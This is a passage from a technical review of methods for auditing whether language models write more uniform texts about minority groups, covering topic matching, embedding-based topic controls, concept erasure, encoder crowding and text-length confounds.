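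Instead of embeddings, the study counts words from published lists. Agency words concern initiative and achievement, and communion words concern warmth and care for others. To compare like with like, the researchers gave every combination $k$ of model, storyteller and country its own baseline $\alpha_k$:

$$\log \mathbb{E}[C_{kg}] = \log L_{kg} + \alpha_k + \theta x_g$$

Here $C_{kg}$ is the number of matching words in the stories for child $g$, $L_{kg}$ is the total length of those stories, and $x_g$ is 1 for sons and -1 for daughters. The ratio of the sons' rate to the daughters' rate is then $e^{2\theta}$.

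Stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words. Words for high assertiveness were 18.9% more common, and words for high sociability were 14.4% less common. The agency and communion differences had the same direction for all 12 storytellers and all 35 countries when the researchers pooled the results by storyteller or by country.

The differences are consistent but small. A 150-word story has about 0.4 more agency words and 0.5 fewer communion words, a difference too small for a parent to notice in a single story. It might matter for a child who hears hundreds of these stories, but the study didn't test effects on children.

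Word counts show what differs, which a similarity score can't. They match readers' judgements better in some categories than in others. Three people compared 50 matched pairs of stories and agreed fairly well with one another. The rank correlation between their judgements and the word counts was 0.67 for communion but only 0.25 for agency and 0.04 for ability. The communion result therefore probably reflects the content of the stories, while the agency result is safer to read as a difference in vocabulary.

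The prompt leaves the subject of the story open, so the study estimates the total effect of the child's gender. Sons may get more agency words because the models write more adventure stories about them, or because the models describe the same adventure differently for sons than for daughters. Adding a subject to the prompt, such as a lost kitten or a voyage to the moon, would separate these explanations.

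The study also doesn't measure homogeneity. Stories for sons could contain more agency words on average and still be just as varied as stories for daughters. Muthukumarana and colleagues could test this with their existing texts by computing the similarity among the five stories from each prompt, which would give up to ten pairs per prompt across thousands of prompts.

### Rewording the prompt as a baseline

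Changing the group label also changes the wording of the prompt, and almost any change in wording can affect a model's output. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they switched the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased one sentence. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two rates. Without the paraphrases, the 14.9% rate would have looked like sensitivity to gender.

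They then reanalysed a published study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. When they compared these effects with a baseline of harmless edits of similar length, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. But when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, a clear gender bias remained after the same comparison.

None of these tests measured text similarity. A similarity gap, unlike a count of changed answers, has a direction. Random sensitivity to wording should make minority texts more alike for some prompts and less alike for others, so a gap in the same direction across many topics is much harder to dismiss as noise than a gap from one chef prompt.

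A similarity audit can use the same kind of baseline. The auditor would word each prompt in several ways ("preparing a special meal for a loved one", "cooking a special dinner for someone dear") and measure how much the mean similarity for a single group changes. If rewording changes the mean similarity for White American chefs by as much as the gap between White and Asian American chefs, that gap is weak evidence of group bias.

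An audit of this kind with 50 topics, three wordings, eight groups and 20 texts for each combination would need 24,000 texts, less than half as many as the main ChatGPT audit. The 20 texts in each combination form 190 pairs with the same topic and prompt. The auditor could then report the direct effect for each topic as well as the average, and show how often the effect changes sign across topics.

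The topics should include some with strong ethnic associations, such as cooking and holidays, and some without, such as a missed train or a broken bicycle. If the gap appeared only for the first kind, the model would mainly be repeating a few cultural details. For some topics, a second set of prompts could hold those details constant too, for example by having every chef cook the same dish.

Fixed-topic prompts can't show which topics a model picks when it has the choice, so the auditor should also run open prompts at the same time, with the same model, length and format. Reporting all the results in raw cosine units would put the total effect, measured with open prompts, on the same scale as the direct effects, measured with fixed topics. The auditor could then see from the topics of the open texts which direct effects matter most in practice.

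## Matching texts and removing topic from the embeddings

An auditor can't always run the model again. The company may have withdrawn it, or the texts may come from real users or human writers. Besides sorting such texts by topic, the auditor can pair each text about one group with a text on the same topic about another group, use an embedding as a stand-in for topic, or remove topic from the embeddings before comparing them.

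### Matched biographies on Wikipedia

Field, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, used matching to test whether Wikipedia articles about women and racial minorities differ from comparable articles about other people. Simply comparing articles about men and women is misleading because more of the men are athletes, so the comparison is partly between athletes and everyone else.

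The researchers collected 444,045 articles about living people, along with the categories editors had given them, such as "Directors of Apple Inc." For each article about, say, an American actress, their algorithm searched the articles about men for the one with the most similar categories, perhaps one about an American actor. Rare categories counted for more, since two American short story writers have more in common than two living people. The researchers discarded pairs that shared fewer than two categories.

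A matching rule can introduce its own bias. Picking the article with the most shared categories favours articles that have many categories, which also tend to be longer. Dividing the number of shared categories by the article's total number of categories overcorrects and favours articles with few. Field and colleagues used an adjustment between the two.

They measured match quality partly by the standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two sets' averages on a trait, divided by the standard deviation. They counted a category as badly balanced if this exceeded 0.1. Because categories are only a proxy for an article's content, they also compared the articles' vocabulary, length and topic mix.

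To test the matching, they drew 500 articles from a single category, such as American football players from Pennsylvania, and found matches for them. Editors have no obvious reason to write differently about players from Pennsylvania and players from New York, so a large difference between the two sets would point to a fault in the matching. An auditor of generated text could run the same test by taking a sample of texts about White Americans in which hardship is a frequent topic and matching it to the rest of the texts about that group. The similarity gap should then be close to zero.

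Matching changed several conclusions. Before matching, the words most typical of men's biographies included "season", "League" and "club". Afterwards, the top words were all gendered, such as "himself" and "wife". The results for article length changed even more.

| Articles about | Average words, before matching | All comparison articles | Average words, after matching | Matched comparison articles |
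|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 902.0 | 711.4 | 942.9 | 959.2 |
| Asian Americans | 737.5 | 711.4 | 792.3 | 854.1 |
| Hispanic Americans | 972.5 | 711.4 | 1,017.2 | 1,026.8 |

Before matching, articles about all three minorities were significantly longer than the comparison articles. After matching, the difference was no longer significant for African and Hispanic Americans, and it had reversed for Asian Americans. The average length of the minority articles also rose, presumably because articles without a good match dropped out. The matched results therefore describe a somewhat different set of people.

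Like any control for a mediator, matching on occupation also removes the part of the bias that acts through occupation. If prejudice keeps women out of professional football, or keeps editors from writing about the women who play it, a comparison of matched footballers can't detect that prejudice.

### Matching in a similarity audit

Suppose an auditor matches each text about group A with a text about group B on the same topic. The matched texts about group B then have group A's topic shares, so the remaining gap is the within-topic part of the original gap, calculated with those shares. Starting from group B instead uses group B's shares. In the earlier stock hardship story example, the first direction would give a gap of 0.053 and the second practically none. Auditors should match in both directions for the same reason they should report both baselines.

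Matching can inflate similarity when one group has too few texts, because the same texts get reused. ChatGPT wrote roughly 5,442 hardship texts about African Americans and 464 about White Americans, so matching them all would mean using each White text about 12 times. A text compared with its own copy scores 1. The 464 texts come from 26 prompts, or about 18 per prompt. If the auditor uses each of those 18 texts 12 times, about 5% of the pairs among them will be copies of the same text, which is enough to raise a mean similarity of 0.60 to 0.62. The auditor can avoid this by leaving out those pairs. Using each text only once also avoids it, but leaves more than 90% of the African American hardship texts without a match.

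The auditor also shouldn't match texts using the same embeddings that will later measure similarity. That would be circular, just as using one encoder for both topics and similarity would be. If the auditor matches each text about group A to the closest text about group B, the two sets will have nearly the same mean similarity wherever close matches exist, regardless of how the model wrote about each group.

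### Matching on words as well as topics

Two texts on the same topic can still differ in ways that make comparing them unfair. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, studied whether Chinese social media users whose posts are censored are more likely to be censored again. Two posts may both be about a large public march, but a censor is more likely to delete the one that calls it a protest than the one that calls it a holiday parade. Comparing how often their writers are censored later would be unfair, because the posts already differed in how likely they were to be deleted.

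Their method therefore matches on two things:

1. It fits a structural topic model in which censorship can change the words used for each topic.
2. It works out every post's topics as though the post had been censored, so that the same words lead to the same topics in both sets.
3. It gives each post a score for how typical its words are of censored posts, beyond what the topics already explain.
4. It pairs censored and uncensored posts that are alike in both topics and score.

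To match texts on topics, the researchers usually require only that each topic's share be above 10% in both texts or below 10% in both. This is still strict when there are many topics. They check the results by comparing word and topic frequencies, using a similarity measure that takes word order into account, and reading matched pairs. In the censorship study, users who had been censored were more likely to be censored again, but they didn't post less.

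The method needs changes before an auditor can use it. Roberts and colleagues warn against matching on text that results from the treatment, and in an audit the group label is the treatment and the generated text is its result. Matching on the score in step 3 would be especially harmful, because the score would identify the words that most distinguish the groups, and the matched texts would be those in which the model happened to write about both groups in the same way. An auditor who wants to estimate a direct effect should match on topics alone, though even this can produce the selection error that arises from sorting finished texts.

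The full method is better suited to records of real use, because the user's request comes before the model's answer. The auditor can remove the group label from each request, match the requests on topics and telling words, and then compare the answers.

### An embedding as a stand-in for topic

Instead of labelling topics, a researcher can put a text's embedding into a regression as a control. In August 2026, Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, worked out when this is valid. The analysis assumes that each text is a mixture of $K$ topics and that its embedding is the average of the embeddings of its words. The expected embedding of text $d$ is then

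$$\mu_d = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_{dk} \, c_k$$

where $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of topic $k$ in the text and $c_k$ is the average embedding of that topic's words. If different mixtures always give different embeddings, then knowing the embedding is as good as knowing the mixture. Controlling for the embedding is valid exactly when controlling for the topic mixture would be. If something other than topic confounds the comparison, such as the user's tone, the embedding doesn't help.

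With $K$ topics, the embedding must also have at least $K-1$ numbers. Suppose there are three topics but each embedding is a single number, with hardship at 0, work at 0.5 and cooking at 1. A text that is half hardship and half cooking has the same embedding as a text entirely about work, so the control cannot distinguish them. BERT's 768 numbers are enough for 769 topics, so size is rarely a problem in practice.

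It is harder to know whether the embedding recovers the mixture. Freyaldenhoven proves recovery for one specially constructed embedding and gives a looser guarantee for the target that a version of Word2Vec, an older word-embedding method, is trained to fit. Similarity audits mostly use transformer encoders such as BERT, which the theory doesn't cover because they don't simply average fixed word embeddings.

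The formula also describes the expected embedding. A real text is a sample of words, so its embedding differs from the expected one by an error that shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of words. Freyaldenhoven's simulated texts have 487 words each, so the errors for ChatGPT's 27-word texts would be about four times as large.

In a similarity audit, the same embedding can't be used both to control for topic and to measure similarity, because two texts with identical embeddings have a similarity of 1, which leaves no difference to measure. The auditor needs a separate embedding for topic, ideally one of the user's request.

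The other problem is that the model of text gives two texts with the same topic mixture the same word probabilities, whichever group they are about. If a language model gives all its Hispanic American cooks a wise grandmother, that pattern can only appear in the mixture as a separate topic, and controlling for the mixture would remove it.

### Scoring a text between a persona and a topic

Another approach is to measure how far a text strays from its topic, rather than holding topic fixed. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced such a score for simulations, in which a language model answers as if it were a member of some group. The score is meant to detect caricature, in which answers exaggerate the group's supposed traits instead of addressing the question.

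GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic, such as a comment by a nonbinary person on how to read guitar music. It also wrote texts for each persona without a topic, and texts on each topic by an unspecified "person". Cheng and colleagues first trained a classifier to distinguish the persona's texts on a topic from the unspecified person's texts on the same topic. If the classifier can't distinguish them, the persona's texts aren't distinctive enough to be a caricature.

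They then found the words that were significantly more common in the persona-only texts than in the topic-only texts, and the reverse. Each word's embedding is the average over the sentences that contain it. With embeddings $a_1, \dots, a_k$ for the persona words and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ for the topic words, the line between the two ends has the direction

$$V = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j$$

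Let $S_{p,t}$ be the texts with both a persona and a topic, $S_p$ the persona-only texts and $S_t$ the topic-only texts. The exaggeration score uses the average cosine between each set and $V$:

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{\cos(S_{p,t}, V) - \cos(S_t, V)}{\cos(S_p, V) - \cos(S_t, V)}$$

A score of 0 means that the persona's texts are as topical as an unspecified person's, and a score of 1 means that they read as if no topic had been given. If the average cosine is -0.30 for the topic-only texts, 0.50 for the persona-only texts and 0.10 for the texts under test, the score is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5.

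In the online forum setting, the scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. They were also higher for broad topics such as health than for specific ones. In one convincing example, on the guitar topic, the nonbinary persona wrote mostly about self-expression and acceptance, while the man persona discussed how clear the guide was.

This score can reveal a shift in subject that a topic control would remove. But it doesn't measure homogeneity, because it never compares the texts about a group with each other. A model could write the same on-topic comment about guitar music 100 times for one group and get a score near 0.

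The persona end also depends on what the model writes about when it is given no topic. Writing as a woman, GPT-4 praised a new vacuum cleaner. Comments by women about cars would then look free of caricature partly because they don't mention housework. This may help explain why women got low scores even though Cheng and colleagues found many gender stereotypes in the generated texts.

The score becomes unreliable when persona and topic are close, as with a nonbinary person writing about gender identity, because the two ends nearly coincide and the denominator is small. In the example above, the denominator was 0.80, so an error of 0.02 in the numerator would change the score by 0.025. With a denominator of 0.05, the same error would change it by 0.4.

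### The news agenda in two forums

Topic can also be removed from the embeddings. Liu and Shu (2026) tried a simple version of this in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, using comments from two political Reddit forums, AskALiberal and AskConservatives. Similarity between comments in different threads rises when many people discuss the same news, even if they discuss it in different ways. Liu and Shu call the shared subject the "agenda" and the shared way of writing the "voice".

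For each forum and week, they took the embeddings, from which they had already subtracted the overall average, and found the single direction that accounted for most of their variation. If $v$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the agenda term for $n$ comments is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i \cdot v)^2$$

They then removed the direction from every embedding, replacing $x_i$ with $x_i - (x_i \cdot v)v$, and measured the similarity that was left.

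Over 366 weeks, the agenda term explained 78% of the weekly variance in similarity for AskALiberal and 44% for AskConservatives. These figures alone don't show that the main direction of the embeddings represents topic. The agenda term and the similarity score come from the same embeddings, so the main direction will often explain much of the score whatever it represents.

A test with news events is better evidence. Liu and Shu chose 30 US political events in advance and compared the weeks around them with ordinary weeks. In the week of an event and the week after, similarity between threads rose by 1.3 to 2.1 units of its usual weekly variation. None of 500 random sets of ordinary weeks produced a rise that large. The agenda term rose by 1.70 units in AskALiberal and 1.25 in AskConservatives, while the remaining similarity fell slightly, by 0.24 and 0.15. Similarity among comments within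 the same thread, which already share a subject, didn't rise either. The removed direction therefore seems to capture what people were talking about in those weeks.

Liu and Shu demonstrate the problem but don't claim to have solved it. An audit of social groups would be harder because the auditor has no calendar of events for checking that the main direction is a topic. If a model uses the same plot in half its stories about one group, that group's main direction may be the plot, and removing it would delete the bias the auditor wants to measure. Finding a separate direction for each group makes this worse, because the most repetitive group loses the most similarity.

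### Erasing a labelled topic

An auditor who has topic labels can remove topic more precisely using linear concept erasure. This method changes embeddings so that no linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers, can predict a chosen label from them. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, introduced a widely used form of the method, with an exact formula that changes the embeddings as little as possible.

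Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used it to clean up text similarity. For embeddings $X$ and an unwanted label $C$, the method finds the matrix $P$ that solves

$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX - X \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Cov}(PX, C) = 0$$

and then adds a constant so that the overall average stays where it was. The condition on the right means that, after erasure, texts with every label have the same average embedding.

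Erasure can make text matching much more accurate. Swiss courts publish summaries of the same decisions in German, French and Italian. With one multilingual encoder, a summary's nearest neighbour was its Italian or German counterpart only 18% of the time, because texts in the same language lay close together. Erasing language from the embeddings raised this to 83%. Erasure also improved the grouping of newspaper articles and congressional bills by policy area, and applying the same erasers to unrelated texts did no harm.

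Fan and colleagues erased the source or language to keep the content. A similarity audit needs to erase topic instead and keep whatever else the texts about a group have in common. This works in a simple case like the earlier example, where 42% of one group's texts and 4% of the other's are about hardship, and the model treats both groups alike within each topic. Before erasure, the mean similarities are 0.329 and 0.297. After erasure, hardship texts and other texts have the same average embedding, and so do the two groups. With equally many texts about each group, the mean dot product is 0.298 for both, which removes the false gap.

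This holds for dot products but not for cosines. Hardship texts vary less around their average than other texts, so their embeddings are shorter once that average has moved. Cosine similarity divides by length, which raises their scores again. With these numbers, the mean cosines after erasure would be roughly 0.35 and 0.30, a wider gap than before. The auditor should therefore compare dot products without rescaling the embeddings. Liu and Shu found a related danger in rescaling after subtracting an average.

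Other information about topic survives linear erasure. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that nonlinear predictors can still recover the erased concept. The remaining information doesn't affect the mean dot product, which depends only on averages when texts aren't paired with themselves, but it can affect cosines and other measures of spread.

Erasing more topics can also remove more of the embedding. Erasing 15 topics removes at most 14 of BERT's 768 directions, while erasing the 9,267 topics in the Danish news study could remove all 768. Fan and colleagues saw no improvement when they erased the source of news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had only a handful of articles.

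### When group and topic overlap

Erasing a topic from the embeddings is risky when most texts on that topic are about one group. Suppose the model puts a wise grandmother in every text about the first group, whatever the topic, and that the embeddings represent "grandmother" and "hardship" as perpendicular vectors of equal length. Erasing hardship should then leave the grandmother vector unchanged.

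But when 42% of the first group's texts and 4% of the second group's are about hardship, about 91% of all hardship texts are about the first group, compared with 38% of the other texts. The average hardship text therefore has a larger component along the grandmother direction than the average text on another topic. The method erases the difference between these two averages, which equals the hardship direction plus 0.54 times the grandmother direction. The simplest eraser removes each embedding's component along this difference, which shrinks the grandmother direction's contribution to similarity by about 22%.

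The auditor can prevent this error by fitting the eraser to a sample with equal numbers of texts about each group on every topic. The grandmother is then equally common in hardship texts and other texts, so the difference between their averages is the hardship direction alone. A balanced sample also helps if the model repeats one stock hardship story for the dominant group. In an unbalanced sample, the average hardship text is close to that story, so erasure deletes most of the repetition.

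Balancing can't help if the encoder represents the group and the topic in overlapping directions. Removing a direction at an angle $\varphi$ to a group feature leaves

$$1 - \cos^2\varphi$$

of the feature's squared length, and its contribution to similarity shrinks by the same proportion. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) measured overlaps of this kind inside five language models. Removing the leading directions for sentiment left 67% to 78% of the squared length of those for expressions of depression, and the reverse. Removing those for political leaning left 82% to 96% of the other two concepts. These are a language model's internal states and not an encoder's embeddings, so the figures only suggest what to expect. If a group feature overlapped with hardship as much as sentiment does with depression, erasing hardship would remove between a fifth and a third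 of its contribution to the score.

A weaker eraser would remove less of the group feature but leave part of the topic. In the example where the model treats both groups alike, closing only half the distance between the average hardship text and the average other text would leave half of the false 0.032 gap.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes SPLICE, a method that erases one label from embeddings while exactly preserving their covariance with another. It is meant for tasks such as removing gender from a set of CVs without losing information about profession. It requires that the two labels share no direction after the embeddings are rescaled to vary equally in every direction.

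Using SPLICE to erase topic while preserving the group label would leave the similarity gap unchanged, including the part that came from one group having more hardship texts. With two groups, preserving the embeddings' covariance with the group label keeps both groups' average embeddings the same, and the mean dot product within a group depends on its average embedding. SPLICE doesn't separate differences in these averages that come from topic from those that come from how the model writes about each group.

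An auditor who erases topic can test for leftover topic and for lost group signal. For the first test, the auditor can shuffle the group labels among texts on the same topic, which keeps each group's topic shares but breaks every other link between group and text. If the shuffled groups still differ after erasure by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from topic. For the second, the auditor can add the same short sentence to every text about one group and compare how much this raises the group's score before and after erasure. If most of the increase disappears, a small gap in the erased embeddings is no evidence that the model treats the groups alike. A planted sentence may be easier to preserve than a real difference in portrayal, so the auditor should try several, including some that are close to the erased topics.

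## Encoder, text length and group words as other sources of similarity

A similarity gap that remains after controlling for topic may still be unrelated to how the audited model portrays people. The similarity score also depends on the encoder, the length of the texts and words copied from the prompt, such as "Asian American woman". Any of these can make one group's texts look more alike than another's.

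### Crowded embedding spaces

Many encoders give unrelated texts a cosine similarity far above the ideal of about 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between embeddings of random words from different sentences in three language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in most layers and nearly 1 in the last. The embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, all pointing in roughly the same direction. BERT's second-to-last layer, which Lee and colleagues used for the ChatGPT audit, was much more crowded than its last.

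Ethayarajh measured single words, but the embeddings of the ChatGPT stories are also close together. Lee and colleagues print ten random pairs of stories about a White American man, with raw cosines between 0.81 and 0.91. In the lowest-scoring pair, one man sits on his porch regretting his unearned advantages, and the other travels the world to find his identity. The standard deviation of the ten scores is about 0.03. If these pairs are typical, the gap of 0.33 standard deviations between African and White Americans is only about 0.01 in raw cosine.

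Newer encoders differ widely in how close together they place sentences. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, encoded the same sentences with three popular encoders. The mean cosine similarity between sentences was about 0.2 with all-mpnet, 0.4 with bge-large and 0.8 with e5-large, although the three perform about equally well in practical tasks. A score of 0.8 is therefore ordinary with e5-large but remarkably high with all-mpnet.

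Fixed cut-offs are risky for the same reason. The research that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined treated answers as convergent if their similarity was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas passed that threshold, depending on how they identified the ideas.

Ethayarajh's remedy is to subtract the average similarity of random pairs from each score, because a score of 0.95 looks high if random pairs average 0 but low if they average 0.99. The subtraction makes each score easier to interpret but doesn't change the gap between two groups.

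When an encoder crowds text embeddings into a narrow cone, the crowding can't create a gap between groups if it raises every similarity score equally. A false gap arises only if something moves one group's texts closer to the centre of the cone than another's. Even a small shift matters in a crowded space, because the real differences between texts take up so little of the similarity scale.

### The same stories under seven encoder settings

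The encoder itself could make texts about a minority seem more similar. Encoders learn from human writing, including its stereotypes, so one might place these texts close together whatever they say. To check whether their results depended on the encoder, Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other settings: another layer of BERT, two layers of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) and three sentence encoders, which are models trained specifically to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings.

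| Encoder setting | African minus White | Asian minus White | Hispanic minus White | Women minus men, all groups | Women minus men, Asian | Women minus men, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, second-to-last layer | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.037 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| BERT, third-to-last layer | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| RoBERTa, second-to-last layer | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.096 | 0.11 |
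| RoBERTa, third-to-last layer | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.095 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.069 | -0.031 | -0.035 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.036 | -0.036 | -0.040 |

The racial gaps are positive in every row, and all three are larger with the sentence encoders than with the BERT setting of the main analysis. Each setting has its own scale, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but one way to adjust is to divide each gap by the spread of scores within a text format. After this adjustment, the African American gap is 0.40 with the original BERT setting and 0.69 with all-mpnet-base-v2 (mpnet), and the Hispanic American gap rises from 0.22 to 0.62. If BERT's crowded space had produced the racial gap, an encoder built for comparing sentences should have shrunk it.

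The gender results are less stable. In all seven settings, texts about women were more alike than texts about men, both overall and among African and Hispanic Americans. But among Asian and White Americans, which gender's texts were more alike depended on the encoder, so any claim about gender in those two groups is unsafe if it rests on one encoder.

The seven settings are not independent confirmations, because two of the encoders appear twice, the three sentence encoders belong to one family, and all the encoders learned from human writing. A bias shared by all the encoders would appear in every row.

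### A test without an encoder

Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided encoders. They had GPT-4 complete sentences with a single word or short expression, such as the sport someone plays. The sentences covered 18 situation cues, everyday activities such as commuting, shopping, taking an exam and talking on the phone. First names signalled the group, with 15 names for each of the eight groups from the ChatGPT audit. For each cue, GPT-4 gave 50 answers per name, or 6,000 in total.

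The measure comes from social psychology. The probability of differentiation is the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ:

$$P_d = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that give response $i$, and $m$ is the number of different responses. Suppose GPT-4 names four sports equally often for one group. Then $P_d = 1 - 4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. If it says basketball 70% of the time for another group and three other sports 10% of the time each, $P_d = 1 - (0.49 + 0.03) = 0.48$, so the second group's answers are more uniform.

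This is 1 minus the earlier double sum over topics, with similarity set to 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others. It measures how concentrated the answers are but not how close they are in meaning, so jogging counts as no closer to running than to chess.

GPT-4 showed no consistent racial bias on this measure. Averaged over the 18 cues, the probability of differentiation was 0.54 for African Americans, 0.53 for Hispanic Americans, 0.51 for White Americans and 0.50 for Asian Americans. Single cues went in opposite directions. For commuting it was 0.40 for African Americans and 0.13 for White Americans, while for grooming it was 0.10 and 0.23. By the table of effect sizes, answers about White Americans were the more uniform for 10 cues and answers about African Americans for 8. (The running text has these two counts the wrong way round.)

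Small changes to the study also changed the results. Lee and Lai made 72 comparisons between groups, four for each cue, and counted how often the original effect fell inside the confidence interval of a follow-up. About 60 matches would be expected if the results differed only by chance. They found one match when they switched to GPT-3.5, one when they used group labels instead of names, and seven when they replaced the word "person" with "individual". They concluded that homogeneity bias is brittle and that earlier findings may partly reflect bias in the encoders.

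The brittleness is probably exaggerated. To measure uncertainty, Lee and Lai resampled the names 1,000 times per group, but their t-tests treat the resamples as independent observations. With enough resamples, any difference would become significant, even one due to chance, and the intervals are so narrow that the results of an exact repeat of the study could fall outside many of them. If we instead use the spread of the resamples as the standard error, only about 12 of the 54 racial comparisons remain significant. In eight of these, the answers about White Americans were more uniform. Much of the apparent volatility is therefore noise, though the remaining results still don't support a general bias against minorities.

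The gender results also look more consistent outside the 18 cues. In a pilot study on eight subjects, including cars, jobs and favourite foods, answers about men were more varied on all eight. They were also more varied overall when Lee and Lai used more general sentences that let GPT-4 choose what to mention.

A single word is too short to show that two stories share a plot or a turn of phrase. Two stories about men who play different sports may both tell how a man overcame prejudice and inspired his community. Both texts in the most similar pair in the ChatGPT audit open with the same seven words, which can't happen when a model fills in only one blank. Lee and Lai acknowledge that the bias may be stronger in longer texts for this reason, and suggest that models may default to stereotyped topics when the prompt is open.

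Their study is therefore fair evidence that GPT-4 doesn't generally choose from a narrower range of details for minorities once the situation is set. It is much weaker evidence that encoders caused the gaps in earlier audits, because it didn't run any text through an encoder.

A more direct test would be to take the stories about White American men, change every "White American" to "African American" and encode them again. The stories would be otherwise identical, so any rise in mean similarity would come from how the encoder represents the label.

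### Longer texts can look more alike

Liu and Shu show how strongly text length can affect similarity. They took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the commenters and subjects were the same at every length.

| Encoder | Mean similarity at 10 words | At 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |
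| mpnet | between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length, with no steady trend | |

DeBERTa is the same type of language model as BERT, while BGE and mpnet are sentence encoders. An encoder trained to compare sentences can still be sensitive to text length.

Part of the reason is that encoders typically average over the parts of a text. Suppose a text's embedding is the average of $m$ sentence embeddings of length 1, and any two sentences have an average similarity of $s$, whether or not they come from the same text. The similarity between two texts is then roughly

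$$\frac{ms}{1 + (m-1)s}$$

With $s = 0.2$, two single sentences score 0.20, two texts of four sentences score 0.50, and two texts of ten sentences score 0.71. The score rises with length because averaging reduces the variation specific to each sentence while keeping what all the sentences share.

If the sentences within each text all say nearly the same thing, averaging changes little and the score stays near 0.20. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that length is not the real cause of crowding. In their controlled experiments, how much the meaning shifted within a text predicted crowding better than length did. Two groups' texts could then have equal lengths and still get different scores because the meaning shifts more within one group's stories. Stories of one or two sentences, like most of ChatGPT's, leave little room for such shifts.

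Text length can account for most of an apparent difference in similarity between groups. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while liberals' comments changed much less. To test whether length explained this result, Liu and Shu created a placebo dataset by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from all groups and months. This preserved the lengths but removed other differences between groups and months. The placebo reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

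The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then their length levelled off. Similarity under DeBERTa also fell and then levelled off. The original analysis had projected the earlier decline in similarity forward, so the levelling off looked like a rise. Liu and Shu sorted the comments into five length bands, compared comments only within each band and averaged the results. The difference was then no longer significant under any of the three encoders.

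In a second data set, from the computer question-and-answer site Super User, length changed in the opposite direction. Answers grew from 103 to 109 words on average after ChatGPT's release. DeBERTa similarity jumped by 1.62 standard deviations and the placebo by 1.90.

### Does length explain the ChatGPT gap?

Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that measure uniformity with embeddings and rated how exposed each is to this problem. They rated the ChatGPT audit medium or higher because it relies on BERT. This rating means that the conditions for an error are present, but the result may still be correct.

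The audit's texts averaged 26.61 words, with a standard deviation of 2.70 words, or about 10% of the mean. In the truncation test, a fifteenfold increase in length raised DeBERTa similarity by 0.064, or about 0.016 per doubling if each doubling adds the same amount. At that rate, texts about African Americans would have to be about 50% longer than texts about White Americans to produce a raw gap of 0.01. If they were one standard deviation longer on average, length would account for only about a fifth of that gap. This estimate is rough because BERT may react differently from DeBERTa and the effect may be steeper for short texts. Lee and colleagues could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the average text length for each group.

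The results with sentence encoders are a stronger defence. On Stack Exchange, which includes Super User, mpnet similarity fell with length up to about 40 words while DeBERTa similarity rose. If BERT behaves like DeBERTa, a difference in length should push the racial gap in opposite directions under BERT and mpnet, but the gap is positive under both, and larger under mpnet. Liu and Shu themselves assessed nine studies that used sentence encoders to compare texts from a single period and rated none of them at risk. The audit's three extra analyses would belong in that category.

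Length is therefore unlikely to explain much of the racial gap in ChatGPT's texts. The same is true of the six-model study in which token-level entropy did not explain the bias, since Lee and Jeon used mpnet there and asked for 30-word stories. In an audit without a word limit, if a model wrote longer stories about some groups than about others, the difference in length could produce a similarity gap even with a sound encoder.

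### When centering reverses a result

Researchers often correct for crowding by centering, which means subtracting the average of all the embeddings from each one. They often then rescale every embedding to length 1. Liu and Shu did this with short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which people wrote with or without an idea from an AI. With the raw embeddings, stories by writers who had received one AI idea were more alike than stories written without one under all three encoders. After centering and rescaling, the effect reversed under all three, to between -0.23 and -0.39 standard deviations.

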